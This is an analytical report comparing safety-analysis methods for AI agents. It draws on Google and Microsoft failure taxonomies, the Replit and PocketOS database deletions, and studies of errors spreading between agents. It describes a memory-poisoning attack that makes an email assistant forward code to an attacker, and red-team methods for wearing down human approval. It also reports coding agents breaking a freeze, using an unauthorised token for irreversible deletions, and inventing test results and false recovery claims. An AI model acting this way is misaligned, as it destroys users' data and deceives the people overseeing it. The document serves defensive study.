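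Shostack also objects to the word "alignment", which Díaz and colleagues use to mean that an agent's actions reasonably match the user's intent. He asks whose interests count if the travel company Expedia uses Google's Gemini model to buy him a ticket. An STPA analyst settles this at the start, when the stakeholders name their losses. An engineer who checks the agent's actions only against the user's intent could miss harm to other people, such as a colleague whose meetings the agent keeps moving for the user's convenience.

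### What Google wrote about many agents

Díaz and colleagues expect companies to run "fleets" of agents, but discuss these fleets only briefly, as a matter of identity and permission. Agents that act for a team need separate identities and clear rules about who may authorize what. Otherwise one user could reach another's data or accidentally trigger an action that affects someone else.

That covers an accident between users, but not one between agents, such as one agent relying on another's mistaken output. The diagram probably explains the gap, because it shows only one agent, and someone examining it part by part would find no connection between agents to consider.

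Google's later *Focus on Agents*, a map of risks and controls, extends the analysis. It divides rogue actions into accidental and malicious ones and keeps the wrong Mike as an example of an accident. It also adds groups of agents, but only under malicious actions, where an attacker hijacks the communication between two agents.

The new map covers disclosure better because it includes some leaks that nobody intended, such as a model repeating personal details from its training data. Its example for agents is still an attack, in which an adversary gets an agent that should be booking a restaurant to reveal the user's health history. The recommended control is broader than the example. Google advises that an agent filling out a form or answering questions should share only information that suits the context. The same control would have stopped the message to Bob if it had been applied to outgoing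 email.

### Microsoft's 27 failure modes

In April 2025, Microsoft's AI red team, which attacks the company's own AI systems to find their weaknesses, published *Taxonomy of Failure Mode in Agentic AI Systems*, a list of ways agents can fail. Bryan, Severi and colleagues report that they carried out a failure mode and effects analysis of current agents and ones they expected to see. They interviewed outside developers, consulted colleagues across the company, attacked running systems, and reviewed code and threat models.

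Microsoft's "Taxonomy of Failure Modes in Agentic AI Systems" calls a failure a security failure if the system loses confidentiality, integrity or availability, and a safety failure if it typically harms users or society. It calls a failure "novel" if nobody has observed it in generative AI systems other than agents.

| | Security | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| Novel | 6 entries. Example: an attacker adds an agent named "security_agent" to a system that already has one, and the impostor receives the real agent's work | 4 entries. Example: an agent that schedules meetings for a global company favors staff in the United States, and people elsewhere get worse hours |
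| Existing | 10 entries. Example: an attacker floods a user with approval requests until the user approves a harmful one | 7 entries. Example: a user discussing one record in a database says "get rid of it", and the agent deletes the whole table |

In the sample scenarios for 13 of the 27 entries, nobody attacks or cheats the system. These 13 are all 11 safety entries and two security entries. In one of the two security scenarios, a manager asks a personnel agent for advice about an underperforming employee, and the agent fires the employee. In the other, agents lose the labels that mark some data as classified as they pass it among themselves, so a user without clearance sees classified data.

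One safety entry, "insufficient intelligibility for meaningful consent", closely resembles the calendar agent's medical leak. An agent asks permission to send an email but doesn't show who will receive it or what it contains. The user agrees, and a sensitive document goes to people who shouldn't have it. An engineer who read this scenario would know to show the user the recipient and the text. Neither the STPA table nor the STRIDE list for the calendar agent included the harm of the scheduling agent that favors one country.

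The 2025 list also has more on groups of agents than Google's paper. Besides losing labels, agents in Bryan and colleagues' scenarios can pass a bias to each other, or use harmful language in messages that a user later reads in the logs. None of these failures requires an attacker. But the entry on hallucinations involves only one agent, which overestimates a melting point and damages laboratory equipment as a result. No entry describes other agents accepting a false figure and building on it.

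FMEA doesn't seem to explain this range. The method depends on tracing each failure's effects, but Bryan and colleagues list effects for only the 10 novel entries, and they list the same six effects for all six novel security entries, so that step did little to tell one failure from another. Microsoft's *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems*, from June 2026, describes the earlier work as based on interviews, "cross-company threat modeling" and early experience, and doesn't mention FMEA.

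The range of people involved is a more likely explanation. According to Microsoft's announcement of the 2025 list, the red team started with failures it found by attacking the company's agents, then had colleagues vet and refine the list and used the outside interviews to polish it. Those colleagues included the Office of Responsible AI, and the company's Responsible AI Standard helped define the scope of the safety column. People who work on fairness and consent probably contributed many of the entries that an attack would not have revealed.

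### Poisoning an email assistant's memory

Bryan and colleagues tested one entry, memory poisoning, on an email assistant built with OpenAI's GPT-4o. The assistant could save facts to a memory, search them later, and decide for itself when to do either. The attack has three steps:

1. The attacker sends an email that looks like a routine question about software documentation. It also describes a new procedure, under which the assistant should quietly forward its replies about the company's code to an outside address.
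2. The assistant saves the procedure to its memory.
3. A colleague later asks about the code. The assistant finds the saved procedure, answers the colleague, and forwards the exchange to the attacker.

Of the 30 test emails, 10 called for a reply, all about internal code. The attack succeeded with 4 of those 10. In the other six, the assistant had not searched its memory before replying. Bryan and colleagues then instructed the assistant to search its memory before responding to any email, and the success rate rose above 80%. These rates are rough because there were so few emails, but the increase clearly came from the added memory searches. The poisoning had no noticeable effect on unrelated emails, so a user would have had little reason to suspect anything.

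This result is a problem for methods that look for failures in each part. An analyst using one would record "does not check memory" as a failure and treat the added instruction as the fix, but that instruction roughly doubled the attack's success rate. The danger came from how the memory, the incoming mail and the forwarding tool worked together, which an analyst is more likely to notice by starting from the loss.

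A saved instruction can also cause unintended harm. Suppose a manager asks the assistant to copy a contractor on questions about the code, and the contract ends in March. The assistant keeps forwarding internal email to someone who no longer works there. In STPA's terms, its process model is out of date. Bryan and colleagues recommend requiring outside approval before the assistant saves anything. That would probably stop the attacker's email, but the manager's legitimate request would still pass. To stop the forwarding when the contract ends, the assistant would need an expiry date on the instruction or a check before each use that it still applies. The list defines memory poisoning as something a "threat actor" does, so an engineer working from it might never consider a case like the contractor's.

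### The seven additions of 2026

Microsoft's update of June 2026 adds seven failure modes. An attacker is part of the definition in six of them.

| Addition | What happens | Attacker needed? |
|---|---|---|
| Agentic supply chain compromise | A compromised plugin, tool description or prompt template brings in instructions that change the agent's behavior | Yes |
| Goal hijacking | Hostile instructions that look like part of the task redirect the agent to a different goal | Yes |
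| Inter-agent trust escalation | A compromised agent lies about its identity or permissions to the agent that assigns the work, which doesn't check | Yes |
| Computer-use visual attack | An agent that operates a screen follows hostile instructions hidden there, for example in text too small for people to read | Yes |
| Session context contamination | An adversary plants data early in a long session that biases the agent's later steps | Yes |
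| MCP or plugin abuse | An attacker exploits the protocol that connects agents to tools, for example with a malicious server that overrides a trusted one | Yes |
| Capability or architecture disclosure | The agent reveals its tools, the structure of its instructions, or what triggers a request for human approval | No |

Even the exception is mainly about attackers. An agent could harmlessly describe its tools to a curious user, but Microsoft lists this as a failure because an attacker can use the information to plan an attack.

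Several of the others closely resemble failures that involve no attacker. An agent that operates a screen can misread an ordinary form, as Díaz and colleagues had pointed out a year earlier. An honest mistake early in a session can bias later steps just as planted data can, and a supplier can carelessly write a misleading tool description. The definitions exclude all three.

The red team's findings help explain the choice. During a year of attacks on deployed agents, the team most consistently exploited human approval. Red teamers wore users down with requests, manipulated agents that didn't reliably ask for approval, or split a harmful act into steps that each looked too minor to review. In some attacks, an outside message led to stolen data without anyone doing more than starting the agent. Prompt injection was the most reliable way in, and one successful injection could poison an agent's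 memory for later sessions. The team could often learn how a system worked just by asking it.

Microsoft describes these frequencies as "high" or "very high" and gives no counts. It also says the findings disproved some of the 2025 predictions but doesn't identify which. The update is good evidence that these attacks work on real products, but it can't show how common each one is or how attacks compare with accidents.

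### Whether attacks reveal anything but attacks

The two Microsoft lists differ roughly as we would expect if people who attack systems mostly find attacks. The 2025 list drew on interviews and responsible-AI staff as well as red teaming, and almost half of its scenarios have no attacker. The seven entries added in 2026 drew mainly on red teaming, and only one can be defined without an attacker. But seven entries is a small sample, and the team may have seen accidents and left them to other parts of the company.

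Microsoft Research's *Red-teaming a network of agents* (2026) shows the same pattern. The researchers attacked a live internal platform where more than 100 agents, each acting for a person, posted in forums, traded and sent each other messages. They emphasize that some risks appear only when agents interact, and that harmless-looking actions can set off a chain reaction. Many accidents would fit that description, but all four risks they report come from attacks they staged.

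In one test, the attacker sent a single message framed as a relay game. Six agents in turn gave up private data and passed on the message, which kept circulating for more than 12 minutes afterward. In another, the attacker got one agent to post a false accusation against a second agent and nudged a few others to support it. The post drew 299 comments from 42 agents, some of which invented evidence.

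In the second case, the attacker supplied the accusation and a little encouragement, and the other agents joined in without further prompting. An agent that had misread a log might have started the same pile-on. Microsoft Research's case studies can't show whether this would happen, because each begins with someone trying to cause harm. The agents' earlier weeks of ordinary conversation might also have contained accidents worth reporting, but the team's purpose was to attack the platform.

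*Securing the future of AI agents* (Shah and Flynn, 2026) reports that Google DeepMind used a taxonomy of attacks to classify flagged events from a million coding-agent tasks, but that most of the events came from misinterpretation or overeagerness, not adversarial intent. This is presumably because the tasks were normal work.

A more charitable explanation for Microsoft's additions is that attacks had changed. In January 2026 developers released OpenClaw, an open-source framework for building agents, and investigators found 336 malicious plugins in its marketplace. In 2025 researchers published 99 vulnerabilities in software for the Model Context Protocol. Microsoft gives both developments as reasons for the update. It presents the seven entries as additions and mentions no removals, so the 11 safety entries from 2025 presumably still stand. A team that uses the whole list would then still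 read about the deleted table and the fired employee.

This is a good defense of the update as a supplement, but it doesn't fully explain which categories Microsoft chose to add. Microsoft also says it made the update because agents that operate screens had moved from research into production. That change brought new accidents as well as new attacks, but the update has an entry only for the attacks. Microsoft's advice to readers also focuses on attacks. It tells them to add the seven new categories to their red-team tests, but its list of actions for the quarter doesn't include checking whether an agent told to remove one record might delete the whole table.

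Some of the new advice would help in both cases. Microsoft recommends writing approval requests from the tool calls, not the agent's description of them, and requiring stricter approval for actions that are hard to undo. An agent that followed this advice would have shown the calendar's owner the email to Bob before sending it. A team that knew only about attacks could still have prevented that accident if it applied the approval rule to routine email.

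On this evidence, a method's name has little influence on what analysts find. Microsoft's red team called its work FMEA, yet just over half the scenarios it listed are attacks. Google DeepMind sorted events by type of attack and found mostly mistakes. The source of the evidence explains these results better, although a red team's job also influences which findings it considers worth publishing.

The procedure is still useful for finding harms that neither kind of evidence is likely to reveal. If the agent never tells Bob about the new time, a red team has nothing to exploit, and a monitor for suspicious actions has nothing to flag. The closest example in either company's 2025 paper is a Microsoft scenario in which a new employee mistakes an agent for a colleague and gives it important information that nobody acts on. Microsoft classifies this as "user impersonation", so an engineer would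 probably respond by labeling the agent as an AI. By filling in the "not given" row of an STPA table, the same engineer would identify the missing message directly.

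## A production database deleted with no attacker involved

Three months after Microsoft published its scenario of the mistakenly deleted table, Replit's agent deleted a real database, although its user had told it to change nothing. Replit is a company that lets people build software by describing what they want, a practice known as vibe coding. The main facts come from public accounts by the user and Replit's chief executive.

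### Nine days at SaaStr

Jason Lemkin founded SaaStr, a community for people who run software businesses. In July 2025 he spent nine days, and by SaaStr's count more than 100 hours, building an app with Replit's agent. According to The Stack, the agent ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.

The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025) reports that on July 18, before the deletion, Lemkin complained that the agent had spent the day covering up bugs with invented data and false test results. He had also declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody may change the software. Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze* quotes the instruction from his screenshots: "NO MORE CHANGES without explicit permission." SaaStr counts eleven such warnings in capital letters. The Register quotes Lemkin giving the same number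 just after it describes a database of fictional people, so some of the eleven may have been about fake data.

During the freeze, the agent ran commands that deleted the records of 1,206 executives and more than 1,190 companies. When Lemkin asked, the agent confirmed that it had done this without permission. According to Fortune (2025), it explained that it had "panicked" when database queries came back empty.

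The agent then told Lemkin that he could not recover the data, because rollback did not cover databases and the agent had destroyed every version. Lemkin tried rollback anyway, and by July 19 he had recovered his records. The Stack points out that Replit's quick-start guide described rollback as covering database changes. On July 20 Lemkin tried another freeze, which the agent also violated.

Lemkin never posted his full prompts or the complete sequence of events, so some of this account rests on selected screenshots. The agent's explanation of its own motives deserves the least weight, because it had just been wrong about rollback and a model asked to explain an action will write something plausible whether or not it is true. The Stack also doubts that "production" is the right word for a quickly built test project. But Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the central fact that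 the agent had deleted live data while working in development.

### What Replit changed

Masad called the deletion unacceptable and promised Lemkin a refund and a postmortem, according to NDTV. Replit's main technical change was to give each app two databases, because test work and live data had previously shared one. According to Digital Watch's *Replit revamps data architecture following live database deletion*, changes now go to the development database, and the developer has to move them to the live one deliberately. Replit also gave the agent access to its documentation so that it could answer questions about recovery correctly. Replit later added a mode for planning without touching the code, and the news aggregator PulseAugur carries the opening of the announcement.

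Even with separate databases, a change to the structure of the test database must eventually reach the live one. According to a summary of Thom's *Building Production-ready Apps with Automated Database Migrations on Replit*, Replit automated that step with a conventional software tool. Replit warns in its documentation that some of these updates need careful planning to avoid downtime or data loss.

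A user can keep talking to the agent safely by switching to planning mode, but SaaStr's reservation is that a freeze typed into the ordinary mode is still only a request that the agent can ignore.

### PocketOS, nine months later

On April 24, 2026, an agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company whose software car rental businesses use for bookings and payments. Its founder, Jer Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, gives the sequence:

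1. The agent, a coding tool from the company Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in staging, a copy of the system used for testing. It came across a credential that didn't match.
2. It decided to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data.
3. It searched for a token, a string that works like a password for software, and found one in an unrelated file. Crane had created the token to manage web domains, not knowing that it could also delete volumes.
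4. It sent one request. Within nine seconds the live data was gone, along with the backups that Railway kept on the same volume.

In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Railway's Mahmoud Abdelwahab confirms the request and the token. He adds that a user who deleted the volume from Railway's dashboard would have had 48 hours to undo it, while a request sent directly by software took effect immediately. Railway has since given both routes the same delay.

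Crane restored a three-month-old backup and spent his Saturday helping rental businesses rebuild their bookings from payment records. Railway recovered the data on April 27, apparently in full, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026). OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an incident record from the same day, lists significant data loss, so anyone relying on it alone would overestimate the lasting damage.

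PocketOS already had the separation that Replit introduced after Lemkin's loss, and the agent crossed it with a token. Crane complains that Railway's tokens can't be restricted. Abdelwahab replies that they can be limited to a workspace, a project or an environment such as staging, and that Crane's token had the widest access possible. But a token for managing domains probably needs access to the live environment, since that is where customers' domains point. Abdelwahab doesn't describe an ordinary token that can manage domains but not delete volumes, so the narrower kind he recommends might not have prevented the deletion.

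### How CAST works

CAST, the STAMP method for analyzing past accidents, has five steps. Red Hat, which adapted the method to software outages, lists them as gathering the basic facts, modeling the control structure, examining each component's part in the loss, identifying flaws in the structure as a whole, and planning improvements.

The third step differs most from an ordinary inquiry. According to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, analysts should assume that the people involved acted reasonably given the tradeoffs and uncertainty they faced, and work out why each action made sense at the time. Listing what someone should have done doesn't explain why they did something else. The notes are about people, but the equivalent for an AI agent is to ask which instructions and inputs made the harmful command a likely output. This doesn't require any view about what the agent experiences.

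Lemkin lost his business records for about a day, and he came close to abandoning data that he could recover. The hazard was that development work could change live data. The incident violated three safety constraints:

- Development work must not change live data.
- During a freeze, nothing may change without the user's permission.
- After any damage, the user must get accurate information about what is lost and what is recoverable.

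The table lists each controller's process model and the feedback that could have corrected it. Most of the entries are inferences because Replit's logs and internal discussions are not public.

| Controller | Process model | Missing feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | The database was empty or broken, so resetting it would do no harm (inferred from its message about empty queries) | Whether the database held live records (inferred) |
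| Lemkin | Development work used a separate database (stated by SaaStr); the agent would obey a freeze (inferred) | Which database the agent was using, and a warning before it deleted anything (inferred) |
| Replit | One database was good enough for the apps people were building (inferred) | A signal that an app now held records its owner couldn't afford to lose (inferred) |
| Database permissions | The agent's credentials were valid, so its commands were allowed (inferred from the fact that they ran) | Whether a freeze was on, and whether a command came from test work (inferred) |

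### Why each action made sense

Developers often wipe and recreate a test database when it looks wrong. If the agent mistook Lemkin's database for a test database, it applied a routine repair in the wrong place. SaaStr reports that the agent had no access to Replit's documentation on backups, so it was guessing when it confidently made the false statement about rollback.

Replit advertised itself as "the safest place for vibe coding" and promoted its product to people with no coding skills, who could hardly be expected to ask whether test and live data shared a database. Critics have still faulted Lemkin for not knowing how the platform worked. The MIT notes distinguish between information that is available and information that a person can observe at the time. The guide to rollback was available, but at the time the platform's own agent was telling Lemkin that rollback wouldn't work.

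Replit also had a reason for using a single database. According to the summary of Thom's post, sharing one made changes simpler, and for a prototype full of invented records there was little to lose. Leveson observes that accidents usually follow some change in a system or its surroundings. Here, Lemkin put real records into what had been an experiment, while the design stayed the same. Replit's later system creates a separate live database when a user deploys an app, which is when the risk increases.

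Railway's permissions worked as designed when an agent deleted PocketOS's production database. Abdelwahab explains that automated scripts had always relied on Railway carrying out any properly authenticated request, and the agent's request was properly authenticated.

In the fourth step, the analyst examines the whole structure and finds a flaw that no single row of the table shows. Lemkin's freeze could reach the database only through the agent it was meant to restrain. His information about test results, the damage and the chances of recovery also came largely from the agent, so when the agent became unreliable, he lost both control and feedback. Replit could have given him a second route for each, with a freeze button that withdraws the agent's write permission and a screen, separate from the chat, that lists available restore points.

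### What a threat model would have found

A threat modeler looking at Replit's original design would have seen an agent with write access to live data. An attacker could have used prompt injection to make the agent delete the records or copy them out. The standard defenses are separating test systems from live ones and least privilege, which means giving each program only the access its task requires. Google's principles for agents also call for least privilege. Either defense would have prevented or greatly reduced Lemkin's loss, even though the modeler would have chosen it to stop an attacker.

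PocketOS is an even easier case for threat modeling. Thieves look for powerful tokens left in files, and ransomware attackers try to destroy the backups first. A competent modeler would probably have flagged both the token and the backups stored beside the original data.

The broken freeze is much harder to find this way. An attacker gains nothing from breaking a freeze as such, so doing so doesn't appear as a goal at the root of an attack tree. The freeze also wasn't part of Replit's design, because Lemkin typed it into the chat. An STPA analyst would have had a better chance of finding the problem. The analyst would draw the user above the agent, which makes "stop making changes" an obvious command to list, and in the last step would ask why a correct command might not be carried out.

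Under STRIDE, the false report about recovery would most naturally count as tampering with the agent's messages to the user. With the usual defense, which protects those messages in transit, the false statement would still have reached Lemkin unchanged. A modeler who imagined an extortionist convincing victims that their backups were gone might recommend a separate way to check, but that attacker is much less obvious than one who deletes the data.

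### Blaming the operator or examining the system

People argued about whose fault the Replit deletion was. The Stack wondered whether Lemkin was gullible and suggested that he hadn't read the manual. Lemkin asked how anyone could use a tool that "ignores all orders and deletes your database".

Bellay, Balint and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Systems with Unsafe Agents*, would call both of these the person approach. The term comes from research on human error and means tracing a failure to an individual, then correcting that person through education, awareness campaigns or discipline. In the system approach, the analyst assumes that people will make mistakes and changes their surroundings to make those mistakes rarer or less damaging.

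For an AI agent, the person approach mainly means retraining the model. Bellay and colleagues complain that researchers have put much more effort into the model than into the interface between the agent and the system it works in. They don't object to retraining, which a system analysis may well recommend.

They also match the "dirty dozen", a list of twelve common causes of human error, with counterparts in agents. Fatigue corresponds to having more context than the model can process, so that it loses track of safety instructions during a long task. That could explain a broken freeze after 100 hours of work, although nobody has shown that it does. Pressure corresponds to false reports of success. For example, an agent given a five-step task carries out only the first and last steps, gets the result, and reports completing all five. Another example is a function labeled "deliver pizza" that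 fires a cannon. Crane's token was similarly misleading, but to the person who created it.

The paper is a short proposal without experiments, so it can't show how much changing the system helps. Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026) provide better evidence in *Replication of Agentic Security Events*. They rebuilt the Replit incident and found that current models wiped the live records in about half the runs with a shared database and in none of the runs without one.

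### The case for better training

Still, some of what happened is hard to blame on the surroundings. Lemkin's instruction was clear, and a competent contractor who received it would have stopped. At PocketOS, the agent searched for a credential that nobody had given it for the task. Designers can't anticipate every route a resourceful agent might find, so it matters whether the agent is inclined to look for one. Abdelwahab says that a person who notices a mistake stops and asks for help, while an agent tends to carry on and may make things worse. He works for the company whose software carried out the deletion, which gives him a reason to emphasize the agent's part, though he admits that Railway's token setup was confusing.

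The false reports are the best argument for training, because no permission setting can make an agent's statements true. Replit's documentation may fix its agent's ignorance about rollback, but it wouldn't have stopped the agent from inventing data and test results.

Training has limits too, as the PocketOS case shows. Crane was paying for a flagship model and had given it explicit safety rules. The rule that the agent quoted afterward prohibits destructive commands in git, a tool for tracking versions of code, unless the user asks for them. It doesn't mention storage volumes. A well-trained model should apply the same reasoning to deleting a volume, which is even harder to undo, and the agent made that connection in its message after the deletion. Better training might lead it to make the connection beforehand in most runs, but a company can lose its database in a single run. Crane concludes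 that system prompts are "advisory, not enforcing" and wants the limits built into tokens and into the software that handles deletions.

The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because CAST can include the model's developer as another controller. Training is one of the developer's control actions, and reports of failures are its feedback. An analyst would ask what Anthropic knew about how its models respond to a freeze, which tests it ran, and whether it changed anything in response to Lemkin's case before Crane's. The public record doesn't answer these questions. When Railway recovered the PocketOS data, Tom's Hardware had seen no statement from Anthropic or Cursor about their part in the deletion.

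A team that builds on another company's model can't retrain it, but the team can restrict what the agent is able to delete and can check the agent's statements about damage against another source. Lemkin told Fortune that he now expects AI tools to "lie" and that next time he would challenge an agent's account of what it had destroyed.

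## Errors that spread through a group of cooperating agents

When a company connects several agents, the recipient of a false statement is often another agent, which may not challenge it as Lemkin now would. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, show how this could go at an imaginary manufacturer:

1. A forecasting agent misreads a bar chart and takes "10.5K units" for "105K units".
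2. A procurement agent orders materials for 105,000 units and pays extra for fast delivery.
3. A planning agent rearranges the factory, moves workers off other products and books overtime.
4. A logistics agent reserves a fleet of trucks and warehouse space in three states.

By the time the managers notice the mistake, the company has committed millions. Only the forecasting agent made a mistake, but the other agents did sensible work from a false premise, and each made the mistake more expensive. In an error cascade like this one, one component makes a mistake and others accept it, act on it and enlarge it, without any attacker.

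In a report for the Gradient Institute in Australia, Reid and colleagues consider only non-hostile agents that a single organization controls. Even under those favorable conditions, they write, "a collection of safe agents does not imply a safe collection of agents".

### How a mistake gains support

A human buyer would probably phone someone to check a forecast ten times the usual size, but according to Reid and colleagues, a language model typically accepts such a figure as a valid premise. If the procurement agent receives the number without the chart, it also cannot tell that the chart was misread.

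A true statement can also start a cascade. In another of the report's examples, an agent that manages a city's power grid says a substation is "stable", meaning it is out of immediate danger but can't yet carry a full load. The agent that writes public announcements takes this to mean "fixed" and tells residents to use power normally. Thousands switch on appliances, and the substation fails again.

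Adding agents to check the work helps less if they all run on the same model. Reid and colleagues describe five agents that look for financial fraud, each with a different job but all built on one base model. Fraudsters find a linguistic pattern that the model misclassifies. All five agents let it through, and the system reports high confidence because they agree.

Agents can also persuade each other of an error. Language models tend to go along with a confident speaker, and each agent that agrees makes the others more likely to agree too. This can distort even a vote if the agents see each other's votes. Using different models would help with the fraud case, but it wouldn't necessarily stop agents from deferring to each other. To address that, a designer could collect each agent's answer before showing it the others' answers.

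Retries make some faults worse. They work when the cause is temporary. If a request fails at random 10% of the time, three attempts all fail only 0.1% of the time. But if the procurement agent's order goes through and the confirmation gets lost each time, three attempts buy the material three times. Retries also multiply along a chain. If each of three agents makes up to three attempts whenever the next one reports a failure, a supplier's failing website may receive 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 requests for one order.

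### What a reviewer is worth

Suppose that 5% of an agent's outputs are wrong and that a reviewing agent misses 20% of errors. If the reviewer's misses have nothing to do with what caused the errors, the share of wrong outputs that get through is:

0.05 × 0.20 = 0.01, or 1%

Now suppose the reviewer runs on the same model. In half the cases it shares the blind spot that produced the error, so it misses every one of those. In the other half it still misses 20%:

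0.05 × (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.20) = 0.05 × 0.60 = 0.03, or 3%

Adding a second reviewer helps much less if it has the same blind spot as the first. It lowers the share from 3% to 2.6%, compared with a drop from 1% to 0.2% when the reviewers are independent, and no number of further reviewers with that blind spot can bring it below 2.5%. Reliability engineers call this a common-cause failure, and their usual remedy is a different kind of check. For the manufacturer, that could be a few lines of ordinary code that compare the forecast with last year's sales.

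The 50% overlap is an assumption, and a company would have to measure the overlap between its own agents. The test has to use errors that the first agent really makes. If the company tests the reviewer on errors that people planted, it may well find a 20% miss rate and expect 1% of outputs to be wrong, when the true figure is 3%. Buying the reviewer from another developer should reduce the overlap, but Reid and colleagues point out that different models often share training data, architecture and training methods.

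Small error rates also compound over a long task. If each step is right with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that all n steps are right is pⁿ.

| Wrong outputs left at each step | 5 steps | 20 steps | 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (independent reviewer) | 95% | 82% | 61% |
| 3% (reviewer with the shared blind spot) | 86% | 54% | 22% |
| 5% (no reviewer) | 77% | 36% | 8% |

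The steps in a real task are rarely independent, and errors tend to cluster, for instance because one unreadable report affects everything that follows. In the extreme case, 5% of runs go wrong at every step and the rest contain no errors. The error rate per step is still 5%, but 95% of 20-step runs are free of errors, rather than the 36% that independence would give. The formula can therefore greatly overestimate how many runs go wrong. It also counts a run as failed at the first error, although a later agent may catch the error, as when a program fails to compile. In the reviewer calculation, assuming independence has the opposite effect and makes a system look safer than it is.

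### What researchers have measured

In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) worked with expert annotators to closely analyze records of 150 runs by groups of agents, and derived 14 failure modes. The annotators agreed well, with a kappa score of 0.88, where 1 is perfect agreement. A language model then labeled a larger set of 1,642 runs from seven software frameworks. The failures fell into three groups: system design, misalignment between agents, and verification of the result.

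The most common single failure in the study was an agent repeating steps it had already completed. Faulty or missing verification accounted for between a fifth and a quarter of failures. In one case, agents wrote a chess program, and the reviewer checked that the code compiled but not that it followed the rules of chess. A reviewer like that may miss far more than 20% of errors, whatever model it runs on. The models in the study date from 2024 and early 2025, so the frequencies are probably out of date. The labels record what went wrong in a run, but not how far an error spread between agents.

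In *From Spark to Fire*, Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested how far a single false statement spreads through a group of agents. They gave the first agent a plausible but outdated notice about a change of data source, then counted how many agents relied on it. Of the six common frameworks they tested, two arrange agents in a chain, two have a central agent that directs the rest, and two have each agent receive messages from all the others. In five of the six, all the agents ended up relying on the notice, including in setups with an agent assigned to review the work or assure its quality.

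The researchers describe the spread much as epidemiologists describe an infection. In each round, every agent that repeats the error has a chance β of passing it to each agent that hears it. If k such agents report to the same listener, the listener's chance of adopting the error is:

1 − (1 − β)ᵏ

In the groups where every agent hears every other agent, the best-fitting value of β, the probability that one source convinces a listener, was 0.37. Three sources therefore convince a listener 75% of the time, even if all three got the error from the same place.

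Agents can also drop an error, with a chance δ per round. The model predicts that an error will grow at first if

βρ(A) > δ

where ρ(A), the spectral radius of the network, measures how strongly the connections feed back into one another. In a group where everyone hears everyone, it equals the number of agents minus one. Take a group of five with the fitted values. The left side is 0.37 × 4 = 1.48, and the right side is only 0.025. To keep an error from growing, the designers would have to reduce β until a message passed on an error less than once in 160 times. The fitted δ was close to zero in every arrangement, so agents that had adopted the notice almost never abandoned it.

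This criterion can miss errors that spread through a strictly one-way pipeline. Nothing an agent writes there comes back to it, so ρ(A) is zero and the formula predicts no growth, but an error can still pass to every agent down the line. An engineer could use the criterion to find dangerous loops, but not to show that a pipeline like the manufacturer's is safe.

How far an error spreads depends heavily on where it starts. In both frameworks with a central agent, LangGraph and CrewAI, an error planted in that agent reached the whole group. An error planted in an ordinary worker reached 9.7% of the group in LangGraph and 15.9% in CrewAI. A team that can add only one careful check should put it on the central agent. Correcting an error early also leaves less to undo. A correction at the second step had to undo one round of bad material, while a correction at the sixth had to undo 3.9. These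 figures measure the amount of cleanup and don't show whether it would succeed.

The near-total spread probably overstates how far an ordinary mistake would travel, because the researchers put the notice in the first agent's system-level instructions, which models learn to trust. In a separate test, they inserted a false claim into ordinary messages. The claim reached the final product in fewer than 12% of runs in nearly every setting when it was stated plainly, but usually in more than 90% when it was presented as company policy or as verified by an administrator. An attacker would choose that wording on purpose, but a mistake can gain similar authority when a coordinating agent copies it into the other agents' instructions.

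*MAS-FIRE* (2026) describes an experiment that injected 15 types of fault into three multi-agent designs by altering prompts, rewriting responses and rerouting messages. According to Meiklejohn's summary in *Getting Up to Speed on Multi-Agent Systems, Part 4* (2026), linear pipelines were extremely vulnerable, while designs that go back over their work scored between 79% and 91%. Under a fault called "blind trust", GPT-5 scored 6.3% and DeepSeek-V3 scored 70.6%. Meiklejohn attributes GPT-5's low score to its strict compliance with instructions. Both models are now old, but a team shouldn't assume that a more capable model will be better at resisting another agent's mistakes.

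Reviewing earlier work doesn't always help. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) contains case studies of agents that estimate probabilities together. In one, the paper traces a pipeline's false confidence to later agents that never checked whether the earlier ones had found any real evidence. In another, agents critiqued each other's answers, and the group dropped a minority view that was correct.

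Cascades are also hard to notice while they happen. In tests with *MAESTRO* (2026), an evaluation suite unrelated to the security framework of the same name discussed below, faulty runs often finished without any error signal. Language models that later judged the same failures sometimes identified different causes.

It may be possible to predict a cascade by testing single agents, if the tests measure how each agent responds to an input that contains an error. In *From Local Errors to System Failures*, Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026) combined such measurements with the structure of the workflow to predict how errors would spread. Across three Qwen models, six workflows and ten sets of tasks, their predictions had an average rank correlation of 0.84 with what happened, compared with 0.47 for a direct statistical fit. Giving the procurement agent an incorrect forecast of 105,000 would reveal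 much more about the cascade than testing whether it orders correctly from a correct forecast.

### The wrong forecast in a threat model and in STPA

Suppose an engineer draws the manufacturer's four agents as a data flow diagram. Because the company runs all four, the engineer may see no reason to draw a trust boundary between them. Going through STRIDE, the engineer would probably write that someone could tamper with the forecast or impersonate the forecasting agent, and would add digital signatures. The mistaken forecast of 105,000 is in the right format, and its signature would be valid because the forecasting agent sent it and nobody altered it on the way to the procurement agent.

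An engineer would do better to draw a boundary around every agent. The procurement agent would then have to treat the forecast as untrusted, and a limit on order size would be an obvious defense. Xie and colleagues built a more general defense. Their software intercepts messages between agents, splits each one into single claims and compares them with claims it has already confirmed. It sends contradictions back to the agent that wrote them. Depending on the setting, it passes unconfirmed claims along with a warning or looks for outside evidence first. It kept the planted error out of the final result in at least 89% of runs.

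With STPA, the analyst starts from the loss, which here is money spent on materials the company can't use. One unsafe control action is that the procurement agent places an order far larger than real demand. The analyst then looks at how the agent estimates demand and finds that it relies only on the forecast, with no feedback from actual sales. An engineer reading this entry would know to add that feedback or to have a person approve unusually large orders.

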